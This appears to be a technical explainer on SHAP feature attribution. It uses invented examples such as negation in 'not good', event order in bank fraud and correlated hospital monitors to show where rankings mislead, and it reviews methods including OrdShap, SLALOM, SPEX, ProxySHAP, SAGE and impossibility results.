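The result depends on how the analyst replaces missing features. With a healthy patient as a fixed baseline, the same interaction is 80 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 80. Conditional SHAP can produce an interaction that isn't in the model. If both monitors read $x$, either reading alone gives an expected output of $2x$, so the formula gives $2x - 2x - 2x + 0 = -2x$. Interventional SHAP gives 0 in this case.

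The size of an interaction also depends on the output scale. Suppose two words each add 2 to the log odds of a class that starts at a probability of 0.50. Either word alone raises the probability to 0.88, and both raise it to 0.98. The interaction is zero in log odds but −0.28 in probability, only because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

### "Not good"

Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0 when it sees neither word, 1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −1 for "not good".

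| Order of joining | "not" adds | "good" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0 | −1 |
| "good", then "not" | −2 | +1 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −1 | 0 |

In the phrase "not good", "good" has a SHAP value of 0, although it has a value of +1 in a review without "not". The interaction between the two words is the model's score with both words, minus its score with only "not", minus its score with only "good", plus its score with neither, or −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2. Each word gets half of this interaction added to its effect alone, so "good" gets 1 − 1 = 0 and "not" gets 0 − 1 = −1.

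Across one review that contains "good" and another that contains "not good", the mean absolute SHAP value of "good" is 0.5. A word that adds 0.5 to every review would have the same score, and so would a word that adds 1 to one review and has no effect in the other. In the negated review, "good" has a SHAP value of 0 because the value averages two opposite effects, yet masking the word there would raise the output from −1 to 0. Even a plot of the individual values, 1 and 0, suggests that "good" had no effect in that review.

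The score also depends on how often reviewers use "not". If four in five occurrences of "good" follow "not", the score falls to 0.2 with no change to the model.

Adding the opposite case, in which "bad" gives −1 and "not bad" gives +1, puts "not" at the top of the ranking. Over four reviews containing "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", its mean absolute value per occurrence is 1, compared with 0.5 each for "good" and "bad". The word "not" has no effect on the output by itself, although a reader could take its rank to mean that it is strong evidence of sentiment.

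Splitting a joint effect between words can also give a word a sign that seems wrong. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress", in which methods that give each word a single score mark both "never" and "fails" as positive. With invented numbers, if "never" adds −0.5 alone, "fails" adds −1 alone and the pair has a joint effect of +3, SHAP splits the joint effect equally and gives the words values of +1 and +0.5. If this phrase is common in the dataset, "fails" could appear as a positive word in a signed summary.

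### When the order of events matters

Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 if a password change comes before a transfer and 0 otherwise. When the change comes first, each event gets a SHAP value of 0.5. When the transfer comes first, the output is 0 whichever events the analyst hides, so both values are 0. Over these two histories, each event type has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.25.

Another model ignores the order and outputs 0.5 whenever both events are present. Each event then gets a Shapley value of 0.25 in both histories, and the bar chart is the same. A ranking of event types therefore can't show whether the order matters to the model. Fraud analysts need to know this, because a thief usually changes the password before taking the money.

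*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. In its game, a hat is worth 3 points and a pair of left and right gloves is worth 2, but only if they come after a bag. The sequence is three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves. This sequence scores 0, as does every subset of it in the same order, so every Shapley value is zero. If the bag were moved to the front, the hats would score 9.

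OrdShap measures such effects by reordering the sequence as well as hiding parts of it. For each feature $i$ and position $\ell$, it calculates $\gamma_{i,\ell}$, the feature's average contribution when it is at that position and the others are in random order. The average of $\gamma_{i,\ell}$ over positions measures the importance of the feature's value. The slope of a line fitted to the $\gamma_{i,\ell}$ measures the importance of the feature's position, and is positive if the output rises when the feature comes later.

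In the bank example, the password change contributes 0.5 in first position and 0 in second, while the transfer contributes 0 in first position and 0.5 in second. Both have a value importance of 0.25, but the slope is −0.5 for the password change and +0.5 for the transfer. For the model that ignores order, both slopes are zero.

Hill and colleagues tested OrdShap on models that predict death or a long stay from intensive care records. Moving events earlier or later according to their slopes generally raised the probability of the class the model had originally predicted. In one record, KernelSHAP gave a bedside glucose test a high value, but OrdShap attributed this mainly to the test's late position. The order of sentences in film reviews hardly affected a sentiment model, but that result doesn't cover word order within a sentence, which is more likely to matter.

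Shuffling, like replacing correlated features independently, can produce unrealistic records, such as one with a discharge medicine before admission. The model's response to such a record may reveal little about how it handles real ones. OrdShap requires sampling over orders as well as subsets.

### Transformers and additive models

An additive model's output is the sum of one contribution from each word. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a simplified transformer can't represent such a model, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output. They argue that this undermines explanations that give one score per word, including SHAP.

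The proof uses a text that repeats one word. A transformer combines information from different words through attention, which takes a weighted average with weights that add up to 1. In the text "perfect perfect perfect", the three words have identical vectors, so their average is the same vector as for a single "perfect". The same argument applies to each further layer, so the network gives the same output however often the word occurs. An additive model that gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5 would have to output 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 for one, two and three copies.

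Real transformers, unlike the simplified one, add information about each word's position, which could reveal the length of the text. Leemann and colleagues reply that undoing the averaging for every possible text would take an unrealistically large network. The proof also requires all the tokens to be identical, but BERT normally starts each text with a special token. The share of attention on that token can fall as the text grows, so it can also carry information about length.

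The experiments are therefore better evidence about real models. Leemann and colleagues trained unmodified transformers, including BERT and GPT-2, on random sequences of ten words whose true effects were additive. When they then repeated "perfect" more times, the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant. Simpler fully connected networks came close to the correct straight line, even though such repetitions would have been very rare in the training data.

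SHAP values for the repeated word were higher than its true weight of 1.5 in short sequences and lower in long ones. The model had learned the wrong rule, and SHAP divided its output correctly. If a model outputs 6 whenever the word appears and 0 when it doesn't, each copy should get 3 when there are two copies and 0.5 when there are twelve. SHAP values can therefore mislead scientists who use them to learn about the world through a model. This is also another reason why a word's score can depend on the length of the texts in a dataset.

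Local accuracy holds for any value function, however strongly the features interact, so the broader objection is wrong to assume that SHAP needs an additive model. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) calculate Shapley values for a game made of pairwise interactions between tokens. KernelSHAP's regression, when run on every subset, gives the exact Shapley values even if its additive model fits badly.

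A bad fit does matter to someone who uses the values to predict what happens when words disappear. For "not good", the predictions are:

| Visible words | Actual output | Sum of SHAP values | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "good" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| "not good" | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The SHAP values add up to the model's exact output for the full phrase, but they give the wrong output for each word alone. The additive fit that minimizes squared error over all four rows is wrong on every row, but its total squared error is half as large.

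Leemann and colleagues propose a different explanation, SLALOM, which gives each word two scores. The value $v$ is the output for the word alone, and the importance $s$ determines its weight among other words:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

In a film review, SLALOM gave "the" a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from a text, SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70 percent less squared error than the next-best method. But in a standard test of how well the scores rank words, SLALOM and SHAP tied, both averaging 0.032. These results are therefore much stronger evidence against using SHAP to predict the effect of deleting words than against using it to rank them.

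SLALOM can't represent negation either. Its output is a weighted average of the words' values, so if "not" has a value of 0 and "good" a value of 1, "not good" must lie between 0 and 1. To output −1, the model would need a separate term for the pair.

### Measuring interactions in long texts

The Shapley interaction index provides such a term. For a pair of features, it averages the interaction over all sets of other features that might already be known:

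$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T).$$

With only two words there is nothing to average, and the index for "not good" is −2. Adding it to the two words' ordinary SHAP values would count it twice, because each value already includes half of it. Removing those halves leaves +1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −2 for the pair, which add up to the output of −1. Similar indices exist for three or more features.

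Shapley interactions between words are easy to compute for short texts. *shapiq* (2024) introduced a software library for these interactions, and shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis* treats the review "I really loved this amazing film" as a game in which the six words are the players and a mask replaces each missing word. That game has 64 subsets and 15 pairs, whereas a 300-word review has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. According to Kang and colleagues, methods that check every possible interaction become impractical beyond about 20 features.

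Their method, SPEX, avoids this search by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words. It writes the output as a sum of Fourier terms, each of which changes sign when one of its words appears or disappears. For "not good", the sum is

$$v(S) = 0.5\,(-1)^{[\text{not} \in S]} - 0.5\,(-1)^{|S|},$$

where the bracket is 1 if "not" is visible and 0 otherwise. Two of the four possible terms are enough. SPEX chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, and then works out which terms are large from the model's outputs.

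Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, with inputs of up to about 1,000 features. They measured faithfulness, the share of the variation in the model's outputs under random masking that an explanation predicts. SPEX was up to 20 percent more faithful than methods that give each feature one score. SHAP is at a disadvantage on this measure because its values must match the model's outputs for the empty and full inputs exactly. In the "not good" table, SHAP and the best additive fit both give "not" a coefficient of −1 and "good" a coefficient of 0, but SHAP's faithfulness is 0 and the best additive fit's is 0.5.

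One case suggests that interactions can help find errors. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92 percent of the time. SHAP ranked the two occurrences of "trolley" as contributing most to the errors, but Butler, Kang and colleagues report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) that replacing them with synonyms such as "tram" changed little. SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four words nearly eliminated the errors. This is good evidence that "trolley" alone wasn't responsible. The evidence for the four-word interaction would be stronger if the paper had also reported the effect of replacing only "pulling" and "lever".

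*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. It also questions a comparison with human annotations, because the annotators marked relevant passages without indicating whether those passages work together.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for an input with 100 features, whereas Mindful Modeler puts the minimum for ordinary Shapley values at a couple of hundred. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number for SPEX about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They observed that when a large group of words has a strong joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Decision trees learn this pattern well, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to predict the language model's output on masked texts, then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy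 in two of the tasks. ProxySPEX's explanations were roughly 15 to 25 percent more faithful than those of an additive regression.

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) improved on this with ProxySHAP, which also trains trees but calculates their Shapley interactions exactly and much faster. It can then estimate what the trees missed and correct for it. Across 54 datasets of tables, texts, images and graphs, its errors were lower than those of earlier methods, often by several orders of magnitude.

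The correction helps mainly with fewer than 30 features. For interactions among up to $k$ of $n$ features, the number of model runs should be much larger than $n^{k-1}$, which is 90,000 for triples in a 300-word review. Without the correction, ProxySHAP can handle more than 1,000 features, but any mistakes in the trees remain. Thies and colleagues could check every subset only for inputs with up to 25 features. For larger inputs, they mostly used models whose interactions they could calculate directly, so the method's accuracy on long texts is less certain.

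### Pooling interactions over a dataset

Interactions can be pooled like SHAP values if the features correspond across inputs. Thies and colleagues note that the interaction indices are linear, so a pair's average index over many inputs equals its index in the average of the inputs' games. Positive and negative interactions can cancel in this average, so a ranking needs absolute values, as it does for SHAP values.

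Interactions between channels are well suited to global summaries. A hospital model with 14 channels has 91 pairs, and heart rate with oxygen is the same pair for every patient. The parts of a model can be summarized in the same way. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to study attention heads, the units that carry out attention in a transformer, on a set of history questions. Heads in the early layers contributed mostly independently, while interactions became more important in later layers, mainly between heads in the same layer.

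Words are harder to pool. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has about 200 million pairs, nearly all of which are rare or absent in any dataset. An analyst also has to decide which occurrences belong together. "Not good" and "good, but not long enough" both contain "not" and "good", but only the first negates "good". Pooling by word pair alone would mix them, so the analyst may also need to record the words' order and how far apart they are.

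The Fourier terms from SPEX and ProxySPEX need to be converted into joint effects before they are pooled. For example, the term for "not" and "good" is −0.5, while their joint effect is −2. Keeping only the largest terms in each text also removes weak interactions, even those that occur in thousands of texts and would matter when added up.

The amount of computation is a further limit. For 1,000 texts of about 100 features each, SPEX would need 20 million model runs and ProxySPEX about 2 million, compared with at least 200,000 for ordinary SHAP.

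An analyst who already suspects a particular interaction can first split a word's or event's SHAP values by context, which takes less computation. In the bank example, transfers have an average value of 0.5 after a password change and 0 before one, which shows the effect of order. "Good" has an average of +1 without "not" and 0 after it. These averages show that context matters, but not that the effect of "good" can reverse. To test for a reversal, the analyst can mask "good" in the negated reviews and see whether the output rises.

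## What high and low scores allow one to conclude

In the "not good" example, "good" had a SHAP value of 0, although masking it would have changed the output. If "good" follows "not" in every review where it occurs, its mean absolute SHAP value is also 0. An analyst who dropped every word with a score of 0 would then change the predictions for those reviews.

The definition of the score does not guarantee that a feature with a short bar can be dropped, or that one with a long bar makes the model accurate or matters in the world. Readers often draw these conclusions, and some of them do hold under extra conditions.

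### A score of zero for a feature the model uses

Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that interventional SHAP can give a feature a value of exactly zero for every case in the data even though the model depends on it. Their main example has two features, and all the data lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring, but points that differ only in that feature have different outputs.

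A smaller example with invented numbers works the same way. A hospital model reads heart rate and blood pressure, each of which is low, normal or high. Every patient has exactly one abnormal reading, and the four possible combinations are equally common. The model's outputs are below, with brackets around combinations that no patient in the data has.

| | Low heart rate | Normal heart rate | High heart rate |
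|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | (+3) | 0 | (−3) |
| Normal blood pressure | −1 | (0) | +1 |
| High blood pressure | (+3) | 0 | (−3) |

For real patients, heart rate alone determines the output: −1 if it is low, 0 if normal and +1 if high.

Suppose a patient has a high heart rate and normal blood pressure, the model's output is 1, and the base value is 0. If heart rate is added first, interventional SHAP fills in blood pressure from all patients, half of whom have a normal reading. The average output is then (1 − 3)/2 = −1, so heart rate lowers it by 1. If blood pressure is added first, the average output stays at 0, and heart rate then raises it by 1. Heart rate's SHAP value is the average of −1 and +1, which is 0.

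Heart rate gets 0 for the other patients too, so its mean absolute SHAP value is 0, while blood pressure scores 0.5. Someone who used this ranking to drop a feature would drop heart rate, which would change half of the real predictions, when dropping blood pressure would change none. Conditional SHAP, which never uses the bracketed combinations, gives heart rate 0.5 and blood pressure 0.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples using linear programming, an optimization method, to search for model outputs that gave a feature zero SHAP values on the data but as large an effect as possible. Training a model involves no such search, so a trained model would produce an exact zero of this kind only by coincidence. Partial cancellation seems more likely, because the training data barely constrain a model's outputs for feature combinations that don't appear in them. They didn't measure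 how often such cancellation happens.

### Permuting the columns

As a remedy, the paper proposes shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values. Every column keeps its values, but each row now combines readings from different patients. The analyst computes SHAP values for the shuffled rows, using the same rows as background data, and averages the absolute values as usual. In the hospital example, some shuffled rows have both a high heart rate and high blood pressure. Heart rate has a SHAP value of −2 in those rows, and its score rises from 0 to 0.5.

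Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the set of all such combinations the extended support. They proved that a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support exactly when the model's output doesn't depend on the feature there. The proof writes the SHAP values of feature $i$ as a difference,

$$\phi_i = A_i f - B_i f,$$

where $A_i f$ averages the outputs with feature $i$ known and $B_i f$ averages them with it hidden. $B_i f$ cannot depend on feature $i$. If the difference is zero everywhere, $A_i f$ cannot depend on it either. The averaging in $A_i$ turns out to be reversible, and reversing it never introduces a dependence on feature $i$, so $f$ doesn't depend on feature $i$. Reversibility is the hard part, and the authors prove it with Lie algebra, a set of tools for operations whose order matters.

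Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so the paper also gives a bound. Suppose the model has $d$ features and its outputs lie between 0 and 1. If feature $i$ has a mean absolute SHAP value of at most $\varepsilon$ on the shuffled distribution $\mu^*$, then some function $g$ that ignores the feature satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu^*}\bigl[(f(x) - g(x))^2\bigr] < d^2 \varepsilon.$$

With 10 features and a score of 0.0001, the mean squared difference is below 0.01, so the typical difference is at most 0.1. But the bound weakens quickly as features are added. The mean squared difference between the model and a constant prediction of 0.5 is never more than 0.25, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $0.25/d^2$. This threshold is about 0.0013 for 14 channels and 0.00005 for 72 hourly cells, which is smaller than the error in many SHAP estimates.

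The bound is also an average over shuffled rows. If only 1 percent of them resemble real patients, the difference for real patients could be up to 100 times the bound. The analyst may have to train a new model to obtain $g$, because masking the feature in the original model does not necessarily produce it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a similar bound for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for the difference between a finite calculation and the result KernelSHAP would reach with unlimited data. The bound holds whether or not that result is close to the true SHAP values, which is useful because nobody has proved how close it is.

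The paper doesn't discuss sequences, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Permuting hourly cells would combine one patient's five o'clock reading with another's at six, so a heart rate might run 120, 70, 95 in consecutive hours. Permuting the positions of a text would produce strings of unrelated words, with padding from short texts in the middle. A model may react strongly to such inputs, so nearly every position could get a sizeable score. A score of zero would still be trustworthy but rare.

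Permuting whole channels seems more sensible. Each row would then combine one patient's complete heart-rate series with another's complete oxygen series, so each series would stay realistic. The proof depends only on which features are known, so it should also work with channels as players, although the paper states it for features that are single numbers.

Word types have no columns to permute, and SHAP's text masker computes baseline SHAP, which the theorem doesn't cover as it stands. The closest equivalent to permuting columns would be to explain texts with some of their words already masked. In the "not good" example, one of these texts would be "good" on its own, where the word's SHAP value is 1, which would show that the model uses it.

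Scientists seem to be fairly careful about dropping features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten recent applications in medicine, environmental science and physical science. Most used the scores to choose features for closer study, such as the top 4 of 32 in work on wastewater treatment. One study, on alcohol misuse, counted a feature as significant if its score was at least twice the average.

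### A ranking is not a selection

Even if the scores show how much the model uses each feature, they may be a poor guide to which features to keep. In *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021), Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen use small invented games to argue that the Shapley axioms can work against the goals of selection.

Suppose three passengers share a taxi, and the fare depends only on the farthest stop. Alone they would pay 6, 12 and 42, so together they pay 42. Their Shapley values are 2, 5 and 35, which is a fair way to split the fare. Now suppose the passengers are features and the fare is the amount of information they provide. The third feature alone provides all of it, so the other two are unnecessary. They still get credit because they can add information when they join before the third.

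*Feature Importance* (2023) also objects that it is unclear why a feature's importance should depend on every possible subset of the other features, even if a game's players may deserve credit for every group they could join. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that Shapley values can give irrelevant features nonzero importance, which makes the values unreliable for feature selection.

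*MinShap* (2026) replaces the Shapley average with a minimum. In the taxi game, the first two passengers add nothing once the third is in the taxi, so their minimum contributions are 0. The third adds at least 30, even when the second is already in the taxi. The minimum therefore identifies the right feature here, but it can mislead when features are duplicates. If two heart-rate monitors always give the same reading, each adds nothing once the other is known, so both have a minimum of 0. Dropping both would lose the heart rate, so an analyst should drop one feature at a time and recalculate.

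The most direct check is to retrain the model without the feature and compare the two models' errors on new data, as in LOCO (leave one covariate out). LOCO has the same weakness with duplicate features and takes one training run per feature, but it measures the change in accuracy that the analyst cares about.

### Long bars for useless features

A long bar shows that a feature moves the predictions, not that it moves them closer to the truth. Suppose a hospital wants to predict a severity index $Y$, which depends entirely on a vital sign $X$, so that $Y = X$. The model also reads the monitor's serial number $N$, which is unrelated to severity. In the training data, patients on monitors with high serial numbers happened to be sicker, so the model learned

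$$f = X + 0.5N.$$

Both features are independent and on a standard scale, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. These are their scores on new patients by four measures, with squared error as the loss:

| Measure | Vital sign | Serial number |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Shapley effect | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 2.00 | 0 |
| SAGE | 1.00 | −0.25 |

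In a standard SHAP chart, the serial number's bar is half as long as the vital sign's, but the model would be more accurate without the serial number.

Shapley effects are Shapley values for a game in which the payoff of a feature set $S$ is $\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S])$, the variance of the expected output given the features in $S$. Like the mean absolute SHAP value, they measure how much a feature moves the output and don't use the true outcomes. The serial number therefore gets a Shapley effect of 0.25, the variance of $0.5N$.

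Permutation importance is the increase in the model's loss after an analyst shuffles one column. Shuffling the serial numbers replaces one irrelevant number with another, so the loss stays the same and the score is 0.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which divides the model's reduction in loss among the features. Its value function is

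$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $f_S$ is the model's average output given the features in $S$, and $f_\varnothing$ is its average output when none are known. In the example, the squared error is 1 with neither feature known, 0 with only the vital sign, 1.25 with only the serial number and 0.25 with both. The serial number raises the error by 0.25 whether it joins first or second, so its SAGE value is −0.25. The two values add up to 0.75, the total reduction in error.

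SAGE values are also the averages of ordinary SHAP values computed on the reduction in loss for each case. Kelen and colleagues similarly propose explaining the squared error. When SHAP values explain the reduction in loss, their signs are useful because a positive contribution always means a better prediction. For text, an analyst could compute these values for each review and average them by word, keeping the signs. A word that often moves the output, but in the wrong direction as often as the right one, would then score near zero.

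Comparing a feature's scores on training data with its scores on new data can reveal overfitting. In the training data, the serial number did predict severity. If it accounted for exactly the $0.5N$ that the model learned from those data, its SAGE value would be +0.25 on the training data and −0.25 on new patients, while its mean absolute SHAP value would be 0.40 on both. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, uses sample splitting to correct SHAP scores and to detect overfitting feature by feature. He notes that SHAP scores for random forests, like the forests' own importance scores, are biased towards high-entropy features. Serial numbers are an extreme case, because almost every monitor has a different one and a tree has many chances to split on them by accident.

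### Measuring predictive power when features overlap

Permutation importance is simple and fast, but it removes only one feature at a time and breaks the link between that feature and the others. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021) found that this can greatly exaggerate the importance of correlated features, because the model must predict where there is little or no data.

The example of the two heart-rate monitors shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the true outcome is twice the heart rate and the model is $7X_1 - 5X_2$, which is always right because the monitors agree. Shuffling $X_2$ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 50, and shuffling $X_1$ raises it to 98. A model that always predicted the average would have an error of only 4.

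The original definition of SAGE uses conditional averages and gives each monitor a value of 2. These values add up to 4, the amount by which the model reduces the loss. But conditional averages are hard to estimate, and Covert and colleagues' algorithm fills in missing features as interventional SHAP does, which gives $X_1$ a value of 14 and $X_2$ a value of −10. The model's predictions are perfect, but the negative value could lead a reader to conclude that the second monitor makes them worse.

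No SAGE value can be negative if the model is ideal, the loss is cross-entropy or squared error, and the averages are conditional. Under these conditions, with cross-entropy loss, the payoff $v(S)$ is the mutual information between the features in $S$ and the outcome. A clearly negative value means either that the feature harms an imperfect model, as with the serial number, or that the calculation used feature combinations that never occur.

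Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets. They drew 5,000 random subsets of features for each (1,500 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits), trained a new model on each subset, and compared its performance with the summed importance of its features. A good measure should give high totals to subsets that predict well. The correlations were:

| Dataset | SAGE | Permutation | Single-feature models | Retraining without each feature |
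|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.967 | 0.978 |
| Bike demand | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.965 |
| Credit quality | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.262 |
| Breast cancer | 0.861 | 0.858 | 0.872 | −0.037 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.487 | 0.486 | 0.487 | −0.454 |

SAGE was best or nearly best everywhere, but its lead over permutation importance was tiny. Retraining without each feature in turn failed on the digits because removing one of 784 pixels hardly affects a retrained model. Even SAGE's correlation there was only 0.487, so adding up the importance of separate pixels only roughly indicates how useful a set of them is. The same probably applies to sequences with hundreds of steps.

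The experiments didn't include the mean absolute SHAP value, so they don't measure how much worse it would have done. Some other results are more favourable to SAGE. On the digits, models trained on the pixels with the highest SAGE values were the most accurate, although single-feature models were better at finding useless pixels.

Covert and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the bank data. When they shifted every month by one, the SAGE value for month fell sharply. Changing the unit of call duration from minutes to seconds or hours showed up just as clearly in the SAGE values. The same check would help a hospital notice that its new monitors record in different units.

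Explaining the loss of each case separately and averaging the results also took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs as SAGE, because SAGE doesn't need an accurate explanation of any single case. Someone who wants to know which channels make a model accurate can therefore skip the local explanations.

### Predictive features that cause nothing

A feature can have a long SHAP bar and a high SAGE value without affecting the outcome. Suppose 20 percent of patients will deteriorate. Doctors notice early signs and order a certain blood test for 90 percent of these patients and 10 percent of the others. If a model's only input is whether a doctor ordered the test, its correct prediction is a risk of 0.69 for patients with an order and 0.03 for patients without one.

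The test order has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.26 and accounts for 53 percent of the variance in the outcome. Ranking it first correctly describes the model, but calling it a risk factor would be a mistake, because banning the test wouldn't save anyone: the order is a sign of the doctors' concern and not a cause of the illness.

Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attribution with causality is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. They argue that most attribution methods describe associations relative to some reference data, and that these can be read as causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Authors rarely state these assumptions, and the assumptions hold even less often. Janzing and colleagues' causal argument for interventional SHAP concerns only how the model's output depends on its inputs. Changing the "test ordered" field changes the model's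 output but has no effect on the patient.

A low score is equally weak evidence that something has no effect in the world. If every patient in the data received the same antibiotic, the antibiotic's score is zero even if it saved half of them. A drug that works by lowering blood pressure may also score low, because it adds little to the predictions of a model that already has blood pressure as an input.

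An analyst needs information from outside the model, such as a randomized trial or defensible causal assumptions, to move from a ranking to a causal claim. The analyst can still use the ranking to choose which features to test. For text, the causal question is often about the circumstances the words reflect rather than the words themselves. For example, "refund" may be the best sign of a complaint, but removing the word from a company's forms would not make customers happier.

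### What happens if a feature changes

SHAP values cannot always answer even questions about the model alone. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied questions such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise the model's output. They cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues (2021), who concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

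The sign of a feature's SHAP value does not determine whether the output would rise or fall if the feature increased. In a model with one feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction, whatever the model's slope. For example, suppose the model is $f(x) = x^2 - x$ and the background data have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. At $x = 1$ the prediction is 0 and the average prediction is 0.6, so the SHAP value is −0.6, but the output rises if $x$ increases slightly.

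Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for local accuracy. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate terms, each feature gets the value of its own term. SHAP has both properties. Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of behaviour near $x$ apart, such as rising and falling, from the feature's SHAP value. Let the specificity and the sensitivity be the user's guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two kinds. Then

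$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

which is no better than a coin toss, with 0.5 for each.

The proof keeps the model unchanged near $x$ and alters it far away, where the background data lie. Depending on how these distant outputs are chosen, a feature can have any SHAP value, whatever the model's behaviour near $x$. The proof requires that the feature can vary around $x$, that some background data lie outside that range, and that the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are.

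The result is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient (the slope of the output at $x$), which is not a complete method, correctly answers questions about sufficiently small changes. Their theorem is also proved for inputs that vary continuously, and they expect it to extend to discrete features only if those features have more than a few values, whereas a word that is either present or masked has two.

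The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't establish how well SHAP does on ordinary models. For simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random and suitable background data, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the SHAP value differs from that of the slope 25 to 50 percent of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test cases per network, they checked whether SHAP values showed which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it at all, for changes of up to 10 percent of the feature's range. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

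These results are a strong argument against using one SHAP value to advise one applicant. They apply less to a global ranking, which averages over many cases. In the one-feature model, a SHAP value of zero for one case means only that its prediction is average, but a mean absolute value of zero means that the output is the same for every case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' theorem extends this to many features, provided that the cases cover the extended support.

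*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports another impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups, which is a further reason to consider treating channels or phrases as players.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model directly on the inputs in question. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the feature, and a user wants to detect a change in output of at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature moves by up to $\delta$. With $n$ random trials, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is at least

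$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials are enough for a sensitivity of 92 percent. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features change together, to about 20,000 for ten features. For a sentiment model, the equivalent test is to mask or replace the word and look at the output, which takes one run per text.

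### Features that settle a prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on different grounds, beginning with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a set of features sufficient for a prediction if holding those features fixed keeps the prediction the same however the other features change. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would become insufficient if any feature were removed. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they construct classifiers for which irrelevant features get larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

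An invented risk score shows how this can happen. Patients on a ventilator get a score of 3 whatever their blood test shows. Other patients get 4 if the test is positive and 0 if it is negative. The four combinations are equally common, so the base value is 2.5. For a ventilated patient with a positive test:

| Order of joining | Ventilator adds | Blood test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator, then test | +0.5 | 0 |
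| Test, then ventilator | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0 | +0.5 |

The ventilator alone determines the model's score, so it is relevant and the blood test is not. Yet SHAP assigns 0 to the ventilator and 0.5 to the blood test.

One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva respond that they doubt Shapley values could be given any meaning that wouldn't mislead the people who rely on them. They also quote an early justification of the method, according to which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0, and argue that their examples disprove this claim.

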